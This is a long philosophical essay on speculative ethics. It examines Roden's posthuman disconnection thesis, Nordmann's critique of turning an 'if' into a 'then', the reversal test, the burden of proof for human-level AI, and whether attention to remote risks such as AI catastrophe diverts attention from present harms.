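The obvious precautionary objection is that some disconnections could be catastrophic, and nobody can show beforehand that a particular one would be safe. Roden replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give a technology up. A sensible rule would require reasonable evidence of harm before banning a technology. But if disconnection is emergent, that evidence will not appear until the process is about to begin, so people have to put themselves in a position to see it. The 2013 paper concludes that trying to create posthumans is compatible with moderate precaution.

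This reply does not fully support Roden's conclusion. Wanting to recognise a dangerous technology is a reason to study prototypes and watch for signs of independence, but not a reason to go ahead with the disconnection. Raus draws a more worrying lesson from the same uncertainty. He warns that people might not realise they were crossing a bridge until they looked back from the other side. If so, it is dangerous even to approach the bridge for a better view.

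The argument also overlooks the difference between reversible and irreversible ways of learning. Suppose that a disconnection would turn out well with probability p, for a gain of G, and badly otherwise, for a loss of B. If nobody can undo it, its expected value is

pG − (1 − p)B

Now suppose that people can first run a trial at a cost of c and stop it if it goes badly, after a smaller loss of d. The expected value becomes

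pG − (1 − p)d − c

With the invented figures p = 0.9, G = 100, B = 1,000, d = 10 and c = 5, the expected value is −10 for the irreversible act and 84 for the reversible trial. People learn the same thing from both, but only the trial lets them act on it.

Roden's definition makes such a trial hard to arrange. Machines that people can shut down by cutting off their power still depend on people, so they have not disconnected. A trial of partial disconnection would be safer. A volunteer could use a removable implant to enter the shared virtual reality and come back to describe it. If the early stages of disconnection reveal what later ones will be like, people can partly evaluate posthumans in advance, and Roden's dilemma is much weaker. Otherwise, only an irreversible experiment would be fully informative.

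People could still learn from a first disconnection how to handle later ones, if they survived it and remained free to use what they learned. Searle complains that Roden's philosophy gives no guidance on existential risks. Such risks could end the posthuman future along with the human one, so this omission is a problem even for someone who values posthumans as highly as humans.

According to Raus, Roden's *Posthuman Life* describes technology as partly self-augmenting, because techniques in one field multiply the possibilities in others, and nobody controls the whole. This weakens the case for precaution, since people can't stop a process they can't identify or control. It equally weakens the hope, expressed in the abstract, that people who became posthuman could shape posthuman life for themselves.

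### The objection that people have always been cyborgs

Some critics think the break Roden anticipates will never come. Critical posthumanists, as John Danaher explains in the essay on the book for IEET, reject the picture of a person as a single, rational, self-governing mind that stands apart from the world. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles has spent decades studying how people "think through, with, and alongside media", according to Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*. She considers it "virtually irrefutable" that technology has shaped humans throughout their history. For her, the posthuman marks the end of a certain idea of the human, rather than the end of humanity. That idea at best fitted people with enough wealth and leisure to see themselves as autonomous.

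The philosopher Andy Clark reaches a similar conclusion from the study of the mind. He and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a process outside the head does the same work as a mental process, it is part of the mind. On this view, when someone writes down the steps of a long calculation, the writing is part of the thinking. People have been building tools into their minds for a very long time, so Clark regards brain implants and intelligent gadgets as "one more move in an ancient game". He writes that anyone who appreciates this will "cease to believe in any posthuman future".

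Roden accepts nearly all of this except the conclusion. If tools and culture helped to form the human mind, then human nature is not fixed and cannot guarantee that later changes will stay within human limits. His best example is the emergence of humans. Early symbols may have created a social world that favoured brains good at language, and those brains then developed richer languages. Such a process helped to turn nonhuman primates into humans. Continuous change through technology is therefore compatible with an eventual break, even if no generation noticed one.

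This reply defeats the claim that a break is impossible, but Clark's history is still some evidence about how likely one is. Farming, writing and computing all transformed the Wide Human, and Roden himself says that no technical change has yet let any part of it function outside the network. But that history would be a poor guide if machines became able to maintain and reproduce themselves, because no earlier tool could.

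### Roden's later doubts about his own definition

Roden's later work makes posthumans stranger and harder to identify than the 2013 paper does. In a passage quoted in *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he allows that they could be "effectively uninterpretable" and that some might be "radical aliens".

His 2018 article develops the idea with a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. Suppose that mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other. The agent could then never work out what it would believe or want after its next change, so the concepts of belief and desire would be useless to it. People who use those concepts to understand others could not understand the agent.

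Roden concedes that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible. The argument also moves too quickly from limits on what an agent can infer to limits on what it can learn. People know from experience that coffee makes them alert, even if they cannot deduce this from its chemistry. A hyperplastic agent might learn the effects of its own changes in the same way, at least when those changes resemble earlier ones.

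The example leads Roden to doubt that any concept of agency covers every possible agent. If none does, the disconnection thesis provides no criteria for recognising a disconnection when it happens, because only agents can disconnect. He even suspects that the Wide Human is another way for people to put themselves at the centre. In *against non philosophical humanism*, Roden (2018) repeats that people could learn about posthumans empirically only by engineering them. *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism*, a conversation published by Konior and Roden (2020), quotes him as denying any access to the posthuman "prior to making it".

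He also argues that a community cannot properly deliberate about becoming posthuman, because the change would alter who takes part in the decision and what standards they use. This undermines his earlier hope that becoming posthuman would put people in a position to judge. If an operation made everyone who had it approve of it, their approval would be poor evidence that they had been right to choose it.

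Officials can still ask whether a group of machines could obtain its own energy and replace its own parts, even if nobody understands what the machines are thinking. They don't need a theory of every possible agent to do so.

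## The charge that speculative ethics turns an "if" into a "then"

Roden wants people to find out what posthumans would be like, even if that means creating some. Nordmann thinks ethicists should stop debating the merits of such beings until somebody shows that the technology is on its way. In *If and Then* he accuses both promoters and opponents of human enhancement of imagining a technology that nobody has, treating its arrival as settled, and then arguing about whether to welcome it. Even opponents who condemn the technology help convince readers that it is coming.

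### From a question about ageing to an accusation of murder

Nordmann calls the mistake foreshortening the conditional. A writer opens with an "if" about something barely possible, follows it with a "then" that calls for attention now, and by the end of the sentence no longer treats the "if" as open.

Ageing is Nordmann's clearest example. If people were ever able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He calls this conditional "true and perfectly legitimate". In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This accusation depends on two further, unstated claims: that research can conquer ageing fairly soon, and that doubters are holding it up.

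Nordmann doesn't name anyone who made the accusation in this form. Aubrey de Grey, whom he quotes, likens defeating ageing to life-saving medicine but accuses nobody. Elsewhere, though, de Grey has dropped the "if" and maintained, according to *Ethics of a long life*, that people who will live for 1,000 years have already been born. Some scientists make a milder accusation in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, where they describe opposition to work on slowing ageing as irrational and argue that the same worries would count against research on heart attacks and cancer.

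The obvious reply is that people can reason about an "if" without claiming it is true. Engineers ask what would happen if a dam burst without predicting that it will. The question about murder is useful in the same way, because answering it requires people to say whether treating a 90-year-old's heart disease differs morally from slowing the process that caused it. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* recommends that ethicists say openly when they are speculating, so that readers don't think the technology is bound to arrive.

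Nordmann accepts most of this. He objects to writers who present thought experiments as foresight. He is content for philosophers to imagine evil demons or brains in vats, because they "do not take them seriously enough to believe them". He even recommends asking people whether, if they could choose any body and mind, they would choose roughly the ones they have.

Evidence can also support an "if". *Tragedy and delight* (Gems, 2011) starts from experiments in which scientists slowed ageing in laboratory animals, lengthened their healthy adulthood and reduced many diseases of late life. Nobody has yet done this in people, but the experiments are specific evidence that slower human ageing is more than a possibility. Supporters can then estimate the benefit of research instead of accusing others of complicity. If a research programme has a 1 per cent chance of giving people a total of 100,000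 extra years of health, its expected benefit is 1,000 years. A funding council can compare that with other programmes, and a member who finds a better use for the money isn't complicit in anything.

Sometimes the "if" disappears through repetition. Nordmann points out that when the *Guardian* predicted lifespans of 110, it assured readers that this was not far-fetched, but its only support was that other people were predicting more. In 2006 the British think tank Demos published *Better Humans?*, a collection with the enthusiasts in the first part and the critics in the second. Its editors discussed hype, then made three practical suggestions that all took radical enhancement for granted. Nordmann thinks their first suggestion should have been to find out which new capabilities people might actually face. That would have taken little effort and helped the critics as much as the enthusiasts.

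### Plumbing as human enhancement

In the same collection, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan defended enhancement by comparing it with farming, plumbing, clothes and transport. He wrote that all of these are attempts "to transcend our nature" and that they have not made anyone less human. On this view, an implant that improves memory would continue a very long history of such attempts.

Nordmann replies that plumbing made the world easier to live in for people who still need water, and was never meant to transcend human limits. Such technologies do change people's values and identities, but they also create new dependencies and new kinds of ignorance, so he doesn't see a movement towards beings without limits. They are also mostly shared systems that make ingenious use of scarce resources, whereas promoters of enhancement propose to upgrade individuals one at a time.

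This reply relies on a distinction between two kinds of technology. Glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra produce what Nordmann calls enhancement effects on people who remain limited. The effects usually wear off, and someone who takes off their glasses sees as badly as before. The technologies that transhumanists imagine would remove those limits and so produce a new kind of human being. Nordmann says the difference lies in people's attitude to technology, regardless of the size of the change. With the first kind, people accept that they are vulnerable and look for tools that help, while with the second they regard vulnerability as an unfortunate accident and want technology to abolish it.

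The distinction is an effective reply to Caplan, because the popularity of glasses is no evidence that anyone can build a body that doesn't age, or that people should want one. But the distinction is hard to apply to new cases. A vaccine gives the body a lasting ability it lacked, yet Nordmann counts it as an enhancement effect. He admits in a footnote that his claim about "all known technology" will provoke counterexamples. And if attitude is decisive, a pill that doubled the human lifespan would be a mere enhancement effect whenever a frail person took it humbly. Someone planning pensions would need to know how many people were taking the pill, but not their attitude to it.

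Caplan's reassurance is the last step in a common pattern. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, cite Steve Rayner's description of this pattern as a "novelty trap". Promoters of a technology announce a revolution, sceptics point out that a revolution would bring new risks, and the promoters then reassure them that the technology is much like what came before. Shelley-Egan and De Jong also warn of the opposite error, a "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss a real change as a repeat of old worries. Nordmann comes close to this error when he generalises about all known technology, because a new technology could be the first exception.

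Nordmann also complains that Caplan and the philosopher John Harris portray sceptics as people who think human nature never changes. He agrees that people have always changed along with their tools, and doubts only that radical enhancement is coming. But the portrait is fair to some opponents, since by Nordmann's own account Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass appear to defend a fixed human nature.

### Whether contentment with the present is a bias

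Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, explain the opposition differently. They suspect that many opponents have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. In one study they cite, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose between combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group chose the service they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the service the other group had.

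To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would be harmful whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no. They must then believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one, and Bostrom and Ord want to know why. Let V(x) be the value to society of an average intelligence x. For a small change δ,

V(x + δ) − V(x) ≈ V′(x)·δ

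A small increase is an improvement if the slope V′(x) is positive, and a small decrease is an improvement if it is negative. An increase and a decrease can both be harmful only if the slope happens to be zero at the present level, or if some other factor is involved.

One possible reply is that change itself does harm. If any change does an amount of harm k, then increases and decreases are both harmful on balance whenever |V′(x)·δ| is less than k. Bostrom and Ord discuss this reply and three others: that evolution has already found the best value, that the risks outweigh the likely gains, and that nobody has a duty to bring better-off people into existence. They accept that such replies sometimes succeed, but not for intelligence. For example, the limits that food and childbirth once set on brain size are now much weaker.

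Nordmann argues that believing human nature is perfect and endorsing enhancement are not the only two choices. He says a person is not a set of dials that someone can adjust one at a time. He also says that Bostrom and Ord have reversed the burden of proof by requiring people who refuse to prepare for an unknowable future to prove that they are not biased.

The second complaint does not apply to Bostrom and Ord's argument. They assume from the outset that a safe and affordable method exists, and they question only people who think using it would do more harm than good. Someone who refuses to discuss the matter because no such method exists has made no judgement for them to test. Nordmann concedes in a footnote that the first complaint does not straightforwardly apply to their second thought experiment. In this thought experiment, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain,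 and a permanent gene therapy makes up for the loss. Years later the poison clears, and people start to become more intelligent than they originally were. Few people would add more poison to stop this, so it is hard to explain why the same level of intelligence would be bad if people reached it without the poison.

But Bostrom and Ord do turn an "if" into a "then" in their conclusion. They write that the case for "developing and using" genetic enhancements is much stronger than people commonly realise. Their argument about using the technology assumes a safe method, but while the technology is being developed, nobody knows whether a safe method is possible or what failures would do to the first children. They also admit that their test is less decisive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. The test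 is therefore weakest for the radical changes that Nordmann was writing about. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in even fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

### Who has to prove what about machine intelligence

Nordmann's model for a burden of proof is the global warming debate, in which evidence came before remedies. He added in 2007 that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a "world-under-water".

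People now do something much like that. A treaty in force since 2024 lets up to 280 citizens of Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, settle in Australia each year. In it, Australia also recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state however much land it loses to the rising sea. Diplomats agreed on these terms while other people were still trying to limit global warming. But this case supports Nordmann, because the evidence of warming came before the treaty.

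Nordmann thinks Bostrom ignored this order when writing about artificial intelligence. In *Better Humans?*, Bostrom remarked that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, and he concluded that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann takes him to mean that anything nobody can rule out deserves serious attention. He compares this to the creationists' demand that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or treat creationism as an equally good theory.

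Nordmann's charge that Bostrom inferred equal odds from ignorance is doubtful. Almost the same passage appears in Bostrom's earlier essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), where he goes on to give his reasons and adds that "in the absence of evidence, we should not rule out either alternative". Someone can follow that advice and put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at either 10 or 90 per cent. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics, Bostrom separates the claim that the scenario deserves "serious attention" from the claim that it has a "substantial probability". The second claim needs much more evidence than the first.

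Nordmann could still object that Bostrom moves too quickly from what is physically possible to what engineers can build. The human brain proves that human-level intelligence breaks no law of nature, but not that engineers can produce it within fifty years. According to *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann said that as a citizen he felt "overtaxed" by the demand to prepare for everything that physics allows, and he wanted scientists to say publicly which of it they could make.

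Nordmann quotes with approval the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart's distinction between devices that people can physically build and objects that exist only in a mathematical sense, but the boundary between the two can move quickly. Urquhart's example of a purely mathematical object is a machine that wins the imitation game, Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a character.

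Bostrom had also tried to show that human-level AI was technically possible. He put the brain's computing power at no more than 100 million billion instructions a second, and calculated from Moore's law that the best supercomputer would reach this figure before 2019. The Summit supercomputer passed it in June 2018, if one of its calculations counts as one instruction. He was less successful with software. Neither of the two methods he described, copying the brain's learning algorithms and scanning a frozen brain with tiny machines, produced today's leading models. But he did expect machines to learn from experience instead of following hand-written rules, and he allowed for methods nobody had thought of yet.

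By December 2026, AI's record in mathematics and in AI research has largely shifted the burden of proof over human-level AI. A planner who assumes there will still be no human-level AI in 2050 now has to explain what will hold it back for another 24 years. The burden shifted in the way Nordmann recommends, because the people making the claim produced evidence. His rule therefore now favours Bostrom's conclusion about AI, but it doesn't support forecasts of unlimited intelligence or of radically enhanced people. Bostrom saw no clear way to predict whether AI research would run into diminishing returns, and nobody has found one since.

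There is a further problem with waiting for proof. An official who refuses to give a scenario any probability still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of B if the scenario came true. It is worth taking when the probability p satisfies

p > c / B

A ministry that rejects a €1 million precaution against a €1 billion loss is acting as though the probability were below one in a thousand, even if nobody has mentioned a number. Nordmann fairly replies that ministries could receive any number of such proposals and cannot investigate them all. People who want the money should therefore bring some evidence, but how much they need should depend on what they ask for. By 2007 there was enough evidence to justify paying a few people to study human-level AI, but not nearly enough to justify banning research on it.

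### Imagining oneself as something else

Nordmann's most ambitious charge is that some questions about enhancement make no sense. He argues that people cannot imagine themselves as "something other than we are", because they do so with their present wants and standards. People who wish for a different body or a different life still want something better for themselves. There is also no neutral position from which to judge an improved species. He asks whether humanity would be better off with more people like Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and wonders if a crowd of them would start fighting. In his view, enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating people as machines with separate functions. They pick a function and ask for more of it, such as longer lives or faster thinking, without saying how this would fit into a person's life.

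This objection does not apply to modest changes. A woman who wants to remember her neighbours' names knows what she is asking for, and Nordmann agrees that people can easily imagine playing the piano like Glenn Gould. The difficulty grows with the size of the change. Bostrom and Ord compare large enhancements to growing up, which transforms a child's mind, and no one considers that bad for the child. But nobody can yet say whether becoming posthuman is worth it, whereas adults have been children and can judge whether growing up was.

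Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen music or poetry, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about the results is a reason to favour enhancement. The example supports Nordmann's charge at least as well, because the tribe could not have known what it was choosing. It might also have wanted to know that its own species would not survive to enjoy the results.

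Nordmann limits the charge in a footnote, where he writes that transhumanists might welcome a singularity because they cannot imagine it, much as people welcome falling in love. His objection applies to people who expect a technology to give them a particular, improved self, since they have to imagine that self. It doesn't apply to most worries about AI, because people can ask whether they could switch off a superintelligent machine without imagining being one.

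### Why accept this promise now?

Nordmann wants people to ask "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" instead of asking what the future will bring. He argues that people have no good standard for judging a distant future. The idea of a fixed human nature is implausible, and the future in question is supposed to leave present values behind. They can tell their descendants what is good for them, or they can give up judging altogether. But he thinks present values are the right standard for judging a promise, because people are being asked to give it money and attention now. They can ask how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem they acknowledge, and what it implies is wrong with them as they are.

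Nordmann's question would have worked well for brain implants in 2006. Researchers promised to help paralysed people communicate, which was an acknowledged need, and had already made some progress. The promise that healthy people would communicate faster than speech met no comparable need, and no evidence supported it. A funder could have told the two promises apart without forecasting anything for 2020. The question also draws attention to devices already in use, such as the electrodes that doctors place deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression. Switching these on or off can change a patient's mood immediately, so it matters who controls them.

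Nordmann thinks people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it supports research that is already being funded. By this test, the automation of AI research is now a proper subject for ethics, since OpenAI has set a target date for it. Regulators can ask the company which problem an automated researcher would solve and why other people should accept the risks, without having to believe in an intelligence explosion.

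The question cannot settle everything. Judging whether a promise is credible still takes some forecasting. A refusal also binds only those who refuse, so a rival company or country may still accept the same promise. And some dangers are not part of anyone's promise. Developers of quantum computers hope to speed up drug discovery, but de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, notes that large quantum computers could also undermine secure communication protocols. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have such a machine. A government that wants to protect its present secrets therefore has to change its encryption before the machine exists, whether or not it finds the developers' promises attractive.

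De Jong proposes that while a technology is immature, ethicists should mainly examine the promises and meanings people attach to it, much as Nordmann recommends, and that they should turn to its consequences as it develops. But de Jong allows that an unlikely consequence may deserve serious consideration early on if its impact could be vast, and people who worry about posthumans or runaway machine intelligence would argue that their scenarios qualify.

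## Whether attention to remote scenarios takes it from present problems

An ethicist can take care never to turn an "if" into a "then" and still spend a career on something that never happens. Critics of speculative ethics object to this cost too. In the talk described in *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that ethicists should not spend on developments that may never come. The argument has four premises:

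1. Ethical attention is limited.
2. Speculation about remote scenarios uses some of it up.
3. Present problems get less attention as a result.
4. Those problems matter more than the scenarios.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because ethicists have limited working hours. But the third does not follow from the first two. A philosopher who stopped writing about mind uploading might take up a present problem, such as hospital consent forms, or might take up the interpretation of Kant instead.

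Suppose that a share d of the hours spent on a remote scenario would otherwise have gone to present problems, and the rest to other work. If an hour is worth R when spent on the scenario, P on present problems and O on other work, the scenario deserves the hour when

R > d·P + (1 − d)·O

With the invented values R = 4, P = 10 and O = 1, this holds as long as d is below one third. Someone can therefore agree that present problems matter far more and still defend speculative work, provided little of it displaces work on those problems.

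### The plea for less speculation

In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later, ethicists had a journal on the subject, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, argued that a new gap had opened because most of this work was too futuristic. They thought this was partly because the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for research on ethics, which was supposed to build public trust.

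Their first example was an implant that routinely reads thoughts. Ethicists discussed its threat to privacy but mostly overlooked how deep-brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, affects patients' moods and personalities. The second example was the promise of much more powerful medical diagnosis. Ethicists paid relatively little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

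The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores opportunity costs, meaning the value of other work ethicists could have done in that time. They accepted that speculation is part of ethics and asked only for less of it. They wanted ethicists to examine the quality of promises and to consider particular products instead of nanotechnology as a whole, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions.

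Their examples show that some topics got less attention than they deserved, but not that speculation was the cause. Later events only partly support them. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), still complained that mind-reading and mind control took up attention that patients needed. But he also cites a 2018 paper in which Frederic Gilbert and colleagues set out to deflate a "bubble" of claims that deep-brain stimulation changes personality. In these specialists' view, ethicists had gone from overlooking the topic to exaggerating it within nine years, so speculation about mind-reading had not kept them away from it for long.

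The privacy question became a practical one for a few patients in 2025, when researchers showed that speech implants can pick up some inner speech. Ethicists who worked on it in 2009 were sixteen years early. Some of their work is presumably still useful, but they could probably have postponed much of it with little harm, which supports Nordmann and Rip's argument.

Early discussions of nanotechnology dwelt on "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the world. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics* (2011), think this probably took attention from more substantial issues, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. Drexler, who had sketched the scenario, later said that fear of it was interfering with research.

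Their other case is the debate over stem cells, in which the moral status of embryos crowded out discussion of informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. However, researchers really were destroying embryos, so that topic was not speculative, and a rule against speculation would not have prevented this.

### Roache's reply and what it concedes

Replying to Nordmann in 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists kept to current or likely issues, scientific progress would continue without ethical guidance and ethics would lose some of its most important projects. She thought ethicists should choose the topics that do most to promote what is valuable, and that how speculative a topic is does not matter in itself. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, makes a similar point about time, arguing that a headache today is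 less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction near Geneva, would destroy the Earth, and had gone to court to stop it. Roache used the case as one example to argue that a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify preparations even if it is extremely unlikely. Hansson answers that particles with at least as much energy constantly strike the planet from space. That is a good reason to dismiss the fear, but somebody had to think about the scenario to find it. A few physicists could do so quickly, so the case supports a short investigation rather than a permanent field of ethics devoted to colliders.

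Roache's reply defeats a ban on speculative topics, but Nordmann and Rip later asked for something milder, and their complaint still applies if topics are chosen by their value, as she proposes. A paper on uploaded minds would then have to be worth more than whatever its author would otherwise have written, and that comparison has to account for how likely the scenario is. Rueda makes the comparison for human enhancement, and accepts that other problems probably have a higher priority and that enhancement should get less academic attention.

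He denies that this is a reason to stop. Many bioethicists who write about enhancement have also worked on vaccine distribution or infectious disease, so choosing one subject does not always mean neglecting the other over a career, though an hour spent on one is still unavailable for the other.

There is also a practical case for a rule of thumb that favours topics with some evidence behind them. Ethicists who judge the value of their own topics may prefer exciting ones, and Rueda concedes that new technologies attract researchers for reasons that are not always good. Even if Roache is right that the aim is to maximise value, the rule might lead to better choices than trying to maximise value directly.

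### Remote scenarios as a way of studying the present

Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, argues that Roache mistook Nordmann's main concern, which was that speculation distorts moral reflection. But Nordmann also complained that speculation uses up scarce attention, so Roache's reply is still relevant. Schick shares that complaint, and remarks that if bioethicists could no longer think about technology more than five years away, they would still have plenty of useful work.

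His more original criticism is that writers on enhancement often make up their own forecasts, with little or no method, and then treat them as probable. Ethicists who write about climate change, by contrast, use forecasts that scientists produced independently, with known limitations and with probabilities attached. On this view, the lack of any outside check on a scenario is a bigger problem than its distance in time.

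Schick thinks some speculation is useful. His best example is a 1974 article in which Willard Gaylin, a co-founder of the bioethics institute now called the Hastings Center, imagined wards of brain-dead bodies kept on life support so that doctors could use them for organs, blood and experiments. No such wards exist, partly because bodies without a working brainstem rarely last long even on life support. Schick thinks the article can still help readers think about organ donation. Readers who find harvesting thousands of bodies repugnant have to ask whether the scale troubles them or the practice itself.

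Schick contrasts it with a 2004 article by Colin Farrelly, who asked which principle of justice should govern the distribution of genes after a "genetic revolution". Schick doubts that the answer could guide anyone, because so much depends on the technology's cost, risk and form. For example, a treatment that requires IVF would affect society differently from a simple injection.

Gaylin's article undermines the second premise, because readers who thought about his imaginary wards were also thinking about a real practice. Tess Johnson and Elizabeth Chloe Romanis defend this use of speculation in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*. One of their examples is the artificial placenta, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. Some writers have imagined it in today's hospitals, where doctors might press black women to accept it while white women were free to choose. The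 scenario draws attention to existing unequal treatment but does not show how common it is, so it complements studies of actual patients but cannot replace them.

Johnson and Romanis also defend speculation that has no near-term use, such as asking whether people ought to embrace a posthuman future and how they would regulate the technologies involved. They defend it because people would need guidance if the technologies ever arrived, and many of those affected would belong to future generations. They require such work to be open about speculating and to address a practical question about what someone ought to do. These conditions would remove much bad work, but they do not determine how many people should do the work that remains.

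*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), a reply to Nordmann and Rip, adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed. The benefit may be mainly theoretical. Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* gives the example of a perfectly safe pill that removes fatigue. Asking whether surgeons should have to take it may clarify what they owe their patients, but it helps little with real drugs, which have side effects.

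### Experiments on public concern about AI

The scarcity argument became prominent in debates about AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as an objection to talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about such risks divert attention from harms that are already happening. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also favours a focus on present concerns, but suggests that this would help to prevent longer-term catastrophes as well.

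Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper's style so that differences in style would not affect the results.

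Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
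| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some apparent effects would arise by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, in one study, immediate harm.

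Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). It did not recur in the third study, which had a larger sample. That study's uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. The ratings also do not measure how people divide limited time. A participant can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a minister who works on one subject for an afternoon cannot use that time for others.

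### Money, research posts and legislative time

Remote scenarios are most likely to compete with present problems where people divide a fixed total. In academic ethics, the evidence comes mainly from counting publications. Rueda cites an analysis in which enhancement grew more than any other topic in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine in recent decades. That growth doesn't show what researchers would have studied instead. He also reports Hazem Zohny's observation that a Google Scholar search finds far more work on "human enhancement" than on "poverty ethics", but this comparison is unfair because people who write about the ethics of poverty seldom call it that.

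Some of the money spent on studying remote scenarios would not otherwise have gone to relieving poverty. The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, so this funding was tied to the science. King and colleagues think it was well spent. Genomic medicine arrived much more slowly than its promoters expected, but the early work helped to produce guidelines and legislation on the use of genetic information. Topics within such a budget do compete, because money granted for work on designer babies cannot also fund work on genetic tests already in use. Work on remote scenarios is therefore more likely to take money from other topics in the same technology's ethics programme than from, say, famine relief.

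The largest imbalances may have little to do with speculation. Rueda cites the "10/90 gap", the claim that 10 per cent of global spending on health research goes to conditions that cause 90 per cent of the world's disease. Ending all work on posthumans would hardly change that share.

Grants suggest that funding for work on AI's present harms did not collapse when the risk of extinction from AI drew publicity. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of such work, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But interest in every aspect of AI was rising, so groups working on present harms might have received even more without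 the attention to extinction.

Legislators and ministers have limited time, so attention to remote scenarios may take it from present problems. The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues, however, that lists of immediate harms can also neglect poorer countries, citing misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

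President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed dangerous capabilities as well as bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, both sets of measures lost its backing. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk concerned potential catastrophes, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle these wider social harms. Whether these harms received less attention as a result depends on what those bodies and governments did and how the ministers at the summit would otherwise have spent their time.

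When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The priorities it announced included fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse, so bias lost attention mostly to other harms that were already happening.

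## Small probabilities and very large stakes

Choosing topics by their value, as Roache advises, means comparing small, nearly certain benefits with huge, very unlikely ones. The standard tool for such comparisons is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one in ten chance of winning €50 has an expected value of €5. According to expected value theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, even if it will probably turn out badly.

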